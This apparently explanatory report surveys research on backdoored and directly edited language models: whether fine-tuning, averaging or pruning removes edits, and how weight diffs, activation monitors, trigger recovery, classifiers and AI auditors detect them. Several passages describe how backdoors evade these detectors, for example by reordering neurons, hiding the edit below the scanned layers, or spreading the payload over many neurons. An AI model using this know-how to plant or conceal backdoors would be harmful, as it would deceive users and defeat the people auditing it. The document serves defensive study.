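Cheng and colleagues draw a more surprising conclusion from their tests of AlphaEdit in Llama 2, that training fewer layers removes more edits. With 1,000 edits, the success rate was 57.8% after training only the edited layers, 60.3% after training only the other layers, and 90.55% after training all of them. However, the paper's main results give the figure for training all layers as 90.55% for GPT-2 XL and 56.9% for Llama 2. The same mismatch occurs for 100 edits. If the paper has mixed up the two models, training all the layers removes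 about as many edits as training some of them.

The result for the unedited layers does not depend on this comparison. When only those layers were trained, edits decayed substantially even though the edited matrices stayed fixed, as expected if the keys shift. Freezing the edited layers is therefore not enough to preserve an edit. Training only the edited layers is an unreliable way to remove one, and it also lowered the score on the new task from about 81% to 65%.

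Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues used poisoned data to train models to answer harmful requests after a long quotation. They then trained the models to refuse 50 harmful requests. The backdoor's success rate fell from 56% to 6% in an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion weights, but rose from 82% to 88% in a similar Llama model with 3 billion. The test used only 50 prompts, so the small rise could be due to chance.

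### Averaging and pruning

Averaging an edited checkpoint with an unedited copy halves a rank-one update, so the trigger produces half the shift. A rewritten neuron loses more because, if the old neuron's weights are negligible, averaging halves both of its readers and its output vector. An input that gave z = 5 now gives z = 2.5, and the activation falls from 24.8 to 5.8. With the output vector also halved, the neuron contributes about 12% of what it did before.

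Pruning for efficiency can also weaken edits. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used a method called Wanda to set a quarter of Llama 3 8B's weights to zero. MEMIT's success score was 95% or 71%, depending on whether they edited or pruned the model first.

Defenders can also prune a model deliberately to try to remove a backdoor. Fine-pruning, a method from 2018, removes the neurons with the lowest average activation on clean data and then fine-tunes the rest. One version, described in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), removes as many neurons as it can without lowering performance on clean data by more than 2.5%.

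A backdoor neuron that is inactive on ordinary text is an obvious target for pruning. Removing the least active tenth of a layer with 12,000 neurons would delete 1,200, which could easily include all seven that Lazarus rewrote. Closed-form edits are also vulnerable because they rely most on the neurons that are least active on ordinary text. In the earlier two-neuron example, the row vector was (0.2, 0.8), so removing the less active neuron would leave only a fifth of the intended shift. Pruning would work less well against a backdoor in neurons that the model also needs for ordinary text, since removing those would damage the model.

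*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) study pruning as a defence against backdoors in language models. Both appeared before Microsoft announced Lazarus in November 2026, and there seem to be no published tests of pruning on Lazarus or on the single-neuron backdoor from *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*.

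## Finding a small edit in the weights

An edit to the weights is easiest to find with a reference checkpoint. If a file should be an exact copy of a published model, comparing the two reveals any edit, even a single flipped bit. Users can check the file without the whole original if the developer publishes a signed cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever any bit of the file does. *Lazare, veni foras* recommends signed records of a model's origin, but notes that they show only who signed a file and whether it has changed since. If an insider edited the weights before the file was signed, it would still pass the check.

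Auditors can't tell from a mismatch what an edit does. Questioning the model may not help either, since auditors rarely exposed the secret loyalties that way. The comparison is also much harder to interpret if somebody has legitimately fine-tuned the model, because the edit is mixed with millions of harmless changes.

How well an edit stands out from the changes made by fine-tuning depends on how concentrated it is. Supervised fine-tuning moves the weights by about 15% of their norm. Replacing one neuron's weights with unrelated values of the same size moves them by about 141% of their norm, roughly nine times as much as fine-tuning typically does. But the dense edit to SmolLM3-3B in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* moved the weights by only 0.54% of their norm, so fine-tuning would typically change each weight far more than the edit did. To find it, an auditor would have to look for a pattern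 across the whole matrix.

### Splitting a weight difference into directions

A singular value decomposition finds such patterns. It splits the difference Δ between two versions of a matrix into rank-one updates, with the strongest first:

Δ = σ₁ p₁ q₁ᵀ + σ₂ p₂ q₂ᵀ + …

The vectors pᵢ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the vectors qᵢ. If a is the vector of neuron activations, term i adds σᵢ (qᵢ · a) pᵢ to the layer's output. Here qᵢ is the activation pattern that the term responds to, pᵢ is the direction it adds to the output, and the singular value σᵢ is its strength. If the difference is a single rank-one edit v rᵀ, then p₁ points along v, q₁ points along r, and the other singular values are zero apart from rounding errors.

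Fine-tuning also changes the weights. In a matrix the size of SmolLM3-3B's, random changes with a relative norm of 15% would have about 0.5% of the original norm in their strongest direction, nearly as much as the dense edit. Real fine-tuning concentrates more of its change in a few directions, so the edit might not be the strongest direction. Reinforcement learning changes the weights by only about 0.1%, so the edit would almost certainly be the strongest direction afterward.

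The strongest directions often correspond to behaviour a model has newly learned. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses them to monitor a fine-tuned model while it runs. In each layer, the method takes the 20 strongest output directions from the difference in the attention output matrix and 20 from the difference in the down projection. It then measures the cosine similarity between each direction and the model's activations at every token, using ordinary conversations to set a normal range for each direction. The monitor flags any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range, then widens the range to include it.

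The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more inputs. If all inputs come from the same population, the newest of n inputs has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the limit falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

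Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine setups in which a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered conversations, and in the ninth it flagged 66.7%. False alarms stayed below 1%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to the trigger's words, which were common in the conversations used for calibration. With different trigger words, the method did much better.

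The method therefore depends heavily on its calibration data. If the trigger occurs there, the monitor will treat it as normal. In an audit before deployment, by contrast, the auditor studies the conversations that match each direction most strongly and can find a backdoor only if some of them contain the trigger.

Such an audit can still reveal general habits. From a million conversations, Zhong and Raghunathan inferred that fine-tuning had taught Qwen 2.5 7B to use emoji. They confirmed this with 50 suitable prompts. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But the lack of a matching direction is only weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on something. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the OLMo training data they sampled, yet no direction corresponded to it.

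### Turning a weight difference into words

Two studies from November 2026 translate weight differences into words, so that an auditor doesn't have to wait for the trigger to appear. Khilar looks for the triggers of the false-agreement backdoors. If a model has been trained to respond to a token, the changes to the matrices that read the residual stream should affect that token unusually strongly. To measure this effect without running the suspect model, Khilar runs the trusted base model and records the typical vector xₖ that each token k produces at each early layer. The token's score sₖ at a layer is the average length of Δxₖ over the matrices that read this vector.

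The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with the mean μₖ and standard deviation dₖ of that token's scores across several clean models:

zₖ = (sₖ − μₖ) / dₖ

The method returns the one word-like token with the highest z at any layer scanned.

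Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on 14 backdoored models based on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the token it returned was part of the real trigger, so an auditor could then try likely completions of the trigger. The procedure also succeeded in all six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, which Khilar reports separately because they had learned the task poorly.

The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. They flagged every backdoored model, but at first also flagged two of six clean ones, which Khilar had trained at a lower learning rate than the comparison models. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed these false alarms.

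An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Recovery fell to 0 of 16 when the backdoor lay deeper than the scanned layers and unrelated changes filled the layers above it. Recovery also failed on all eight models whose training had penalised the signal the method measures, although their backdoors still worked every time. In each of the eight, the trigger ranked first at some single point in the network, so the information was present but the rule for combining layers failed to recover it.

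The method detects a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that makes it work. Restoring every scanned matrix to its original values left the attack success rate at 97%. In one model, the trigger still ranked first after further training had destroyed the backdoor.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) mainly looked for the hidden behaviour. They trained five backdoors into copies of Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model give a fixed reply, two made it bring whales into ordinary answers, one stopped it from refusing requests, and one made it criticise a public figure. They took the strongest output directions of each layer's weight difference and turned each into a ranked list of tokens.

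The simplest way to make such a list is to multiply the direction by the model's final matrix, but this leaves out the effect of later layers. A more accurate method first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would alter the final residual stream. The best version averages this effect separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups that produce incoherent results.

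Petrowitsch and colleagues tested 12 settings. They trained the refusal backdoor in two ways. For every backdoor, they also made a second version that avoided leaving signs on text without the trigger. The best decoding method put a word describing the behaviour among the top ten of 72,558 tokens in 11 settings, while the simplest method did so in only two.

These figures make the task look easier than it is, because the experimenters already knew which words to look for. They trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. For one version of the refusal backdoor, refusal words ranked just as high in the control model, so the method had detected training on refusals rather than a backdoor.

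Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for triggers, using directions from the matrices that read the residual stream. A trigger word ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors, but only 112th and 811th for the other two. In those three cases, it also ranked high in the controls. A high rank therefore shows only that training taught the model to detect a word, and the auditor still has to test whether the word changes the model's behaviour.

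Comparing the models' outputs on ordinary text found the whale backdoors just as well, but it failed on versions trained to show no signs of the backdoor on such text. The weight comparison still found those versions but failed on others, including one whose neurons had been reordered. Reordering neurons consistently doesn't change what a model computes, but it makes direct subtraction of the weights misleading. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of comparison because each failed against some attempts to hide the backdoor.

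Both studies tested only backdoors installed by training. Poisoned examples made up 12.5% of the data in one study and 20% to 50% in the other, and a smaller share might leave a weaker trace. ROME and BadEdit change only down projections, which Khilar's score doesn't cover, but the output directions that Petrowitsch and colleagues decode include changes to those matrices. If the model isn't also fine-tuned, such an edit should be easier to decode than the backdoors they tested, because it would be the only change to the weights.

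### Checkpoints without a reference

Without a reference, an auditor has to judge whether the weights look unusual in themselves. Lazarus, which rewrites a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer, gives an auditor something to look for because its payload requires strong outputs. Since |SiLU(z)| is never larger than |z|, the length of neuron n's contribution for an input h is at most

‖gₙ‖ × ‖uₙ‖ × ‖dₙ‖ × ‖h‖²

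A large contribution therefore requires a large product of the three vector lengths.

The researchers collected 114 Lazarus-edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. They measured five features of the last feed-forward layer:

- how extreme the product of a neuron's three vector lengths is
- how close a neuron comes to the top or bottom of the layer in all three lengths
- how long the longest output vector is
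- how closely that neuron's two input vectors point in the same direction
- how closely its output vector points towards a single token

A simple classifier, trained on 151 of the checkpoints and tested on the other 66, caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean checkpoints, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 26%. The edited checkpoints were variants of only three base models, and many differed only in the settings used to fit them. The test set therefore contained checkpoints very similar to the training examples, and the classifier may do worse on other models or other kinds of edit.

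Even a false-alarm rate of 9.7% is too high for screening a large public collection of checkpoints. If one in 1,000 contained such an edit, only about one alarm in 107 would be correct.

*Lazare, veni foras* also tested AI models as auditors. Each checkpoint went to a new session of GPT-6 Astra and another of Claude Opus 5.5. The auditors had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model, with no reference checkpoint or information about the edit:

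| Result | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited checkpoints flagged | 72.8% | 56.1% |
| Edited checkpoints called clean | 0% | 41.2% |
| Edited checkpoints without a verdict | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Clean checkpoints flagged | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Clean checkpoints called clean | 0% | 93.2% |
| Clean checkpoints without a verdict | 99.0% | 4.9% |

A warning from Astra was stronger evidence of an edit than one from the classifier, because Astra wrongly flagged only one of 103 clean checkpoints. If one checkpoint in 1,000 were edited, about 7% of Astra's warnings would be correct, though this estimate is based on that single false alarm. Astra never labelled a checkpoint clean, so it could not be used to rule out an edit. Opus labelled 143 checkpoints clean, but 47 of them were edited.

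Such an audit can easily mislead. In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in a Nemotron checkpoint and recovered the payload, but an example in its instructions happened to name one of those neurons. In the unedited checkpoint, Opus mistook a large activation for tampering, though activations of that kind are common in clean models.

### Screening adapters

An adapter shared as a separate file is easier to inspect than a merged one because the file contains the weight difference. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and a detector that reads their raw weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) instead detects backdoors using summary statistics of the weight change.

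*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) keeps more detail than such a summary but far less than the raw weights. It divides each update by attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. It then reduces the singular values of each head's change to 16 numbers, which include the largest values and measures of how concentrated the change is. A simple classifier learns which patterns in these numbers accompany backdoors.

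They report the probability that a backdoored adapter receives a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. These are the results for adapters to Llama-2-7B:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Attacks and adapter types included in training | 0.999 |
| One of four attacks on a news-sorting task left out of training, average | 0.943 |
| An attack in a different style left out | 0.635 |
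| An adapter type called AdaLoRA left out | 0.263 |

On the four news-sorting attacks, *PEFTGuard* averaged 0.840 with training limited to 24 hours, and the summary-statistics detector averaged 0.468. The *Z-PEFT* score of 0.263 for AdaLoRA is much worse than guessing, because clean adapters were usually rated more suspicious than backdoored ones. AdaLoRA distributes its capacity differently among matrices, which probably changes the patterns the classifier uses.

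Pitzalis and colleagues also report accuracy, but they chose the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters, which a real auditor would not know. They did not test attackers who try to imitate the patterns of clean adapters. The collection covers only two of the attention matrices, while the most effective backdoors in *LoRATK* were in the feed-forward layers.

### Lessons from TrojAI

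Detectors in the TrojAI programme also performed poorly on unfamiliar models. Reese and colleagues report that the detectors easily overfitted to a particular round of tests and were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the suspect model. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that different approaches had different weaknesses.

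Analysing the weights was fast and worked best on small models when a set of reference models was available. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, was arguably more successful as models grew, but it needed much more computing power.

The later Lazarus experiments included edited models with 27 and 31 billion weights, so model size alone doesn't rule out weight analysis. But the auditors' classifier in those experiments looked for one known kind of edit in one layer, which is a much narrower task than finding any kind of backdoor anywhere in a model.

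False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI because clean models can learn weaknesses that resemble backdoors, which Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans. For example, an image classifier might associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut. An input that reliably causes strange behaviour therefore doesn't prove that somebody planted the behaviour.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

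Better detectors cannot catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. The guarantee depends on whether the auditor can only query the model or can also read its weights.

The result covers any classifier if the auditor can only query it. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. When an input contains a valid signature, the classifier changes its answer. Without the key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. Somebody who reads the weights may still be able to see the backdoor.

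The stronger result holds even if the auditor has the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two simple training methods. One uses random Fourier features, which are waves with randomly chosen frequencies. The other trains a network with a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. The altered numbers contain a secret structure, but no efficient algorithm can tell them from truly random ones unless it can solve mathematical problems that researchers believe are infeasible.

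In that setting, the attacker controls the training and the auditor has no clean copy of the same model. The proof doesn't mean that someone could edit a finished checkpoint without making it differ from its reference copy. It also doesn't cover transformers.

Later work comes closer to current language models. Khilar, Choudhary and others report that hidden behaviour can also be made undetectable from the weights in pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process images. Bogdanov and others proved a version of this for some deep feedforward networks that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. Vision transformers share much with language models, but a proof about image models does not automatically apply to models that generate text.

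These proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights, as a direct editor can. But Kaneko argues that if a backdoor is installed by training on poisoned data, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct its trigger check, because training can install only a check that it is able to learn. Khilar sees the recovered triggers as an example of this. Direct edits may therefore be harder to find than trained backdoors in principle, but ROME, BadEdit and Lazarus don't use the cryptographic constructions that the proofs require.

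### Whether smaller edits are harder to find

An auditor who has an exact copy of the original weights can detect an edit of any size. Changing fewer weights can also make an edit easier to understand. For example, rewriting one neuron changes only three vectors, and the output vector shows which tokens the neuron promotes.

An edit that changes more weights may be harder to find without the original weights for comparison. A matrix with 2,048 rows has up to 2,048 singular directions, whose typical strength is 1/√2,048, or about 2.2% of the matrix's norm. The dense edit to SmolLM3-3B had a strength of 0.54%, about a quarter as much, so it would not stand out unless the auditor could subtract the original weights first. The edit changed each neuron's output vector only slightly and left the input vectors the same, so an auditor using the features that reveal Lazarus would probably miss it.

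A single bit flip can be easy or very hard to detect, depending on how much it changes the weight. A simple search for extreme values would find a flipped top exponent bit, but not a flip that leaves the weight within its usual range.

Spreading a payload over more neurons could also make each one less conspicuous. If k neurons contribute equally, the minimum product of vector lengths for each falls to 1/k of the single-neuron value. *Lazare, veni foras* proves a more general form of this limit but states that the proof doesn't show that detection gets worse. Its detection tests covered only edits of fewer than ten neurons, so they don't show whether larger edits are harder to find.
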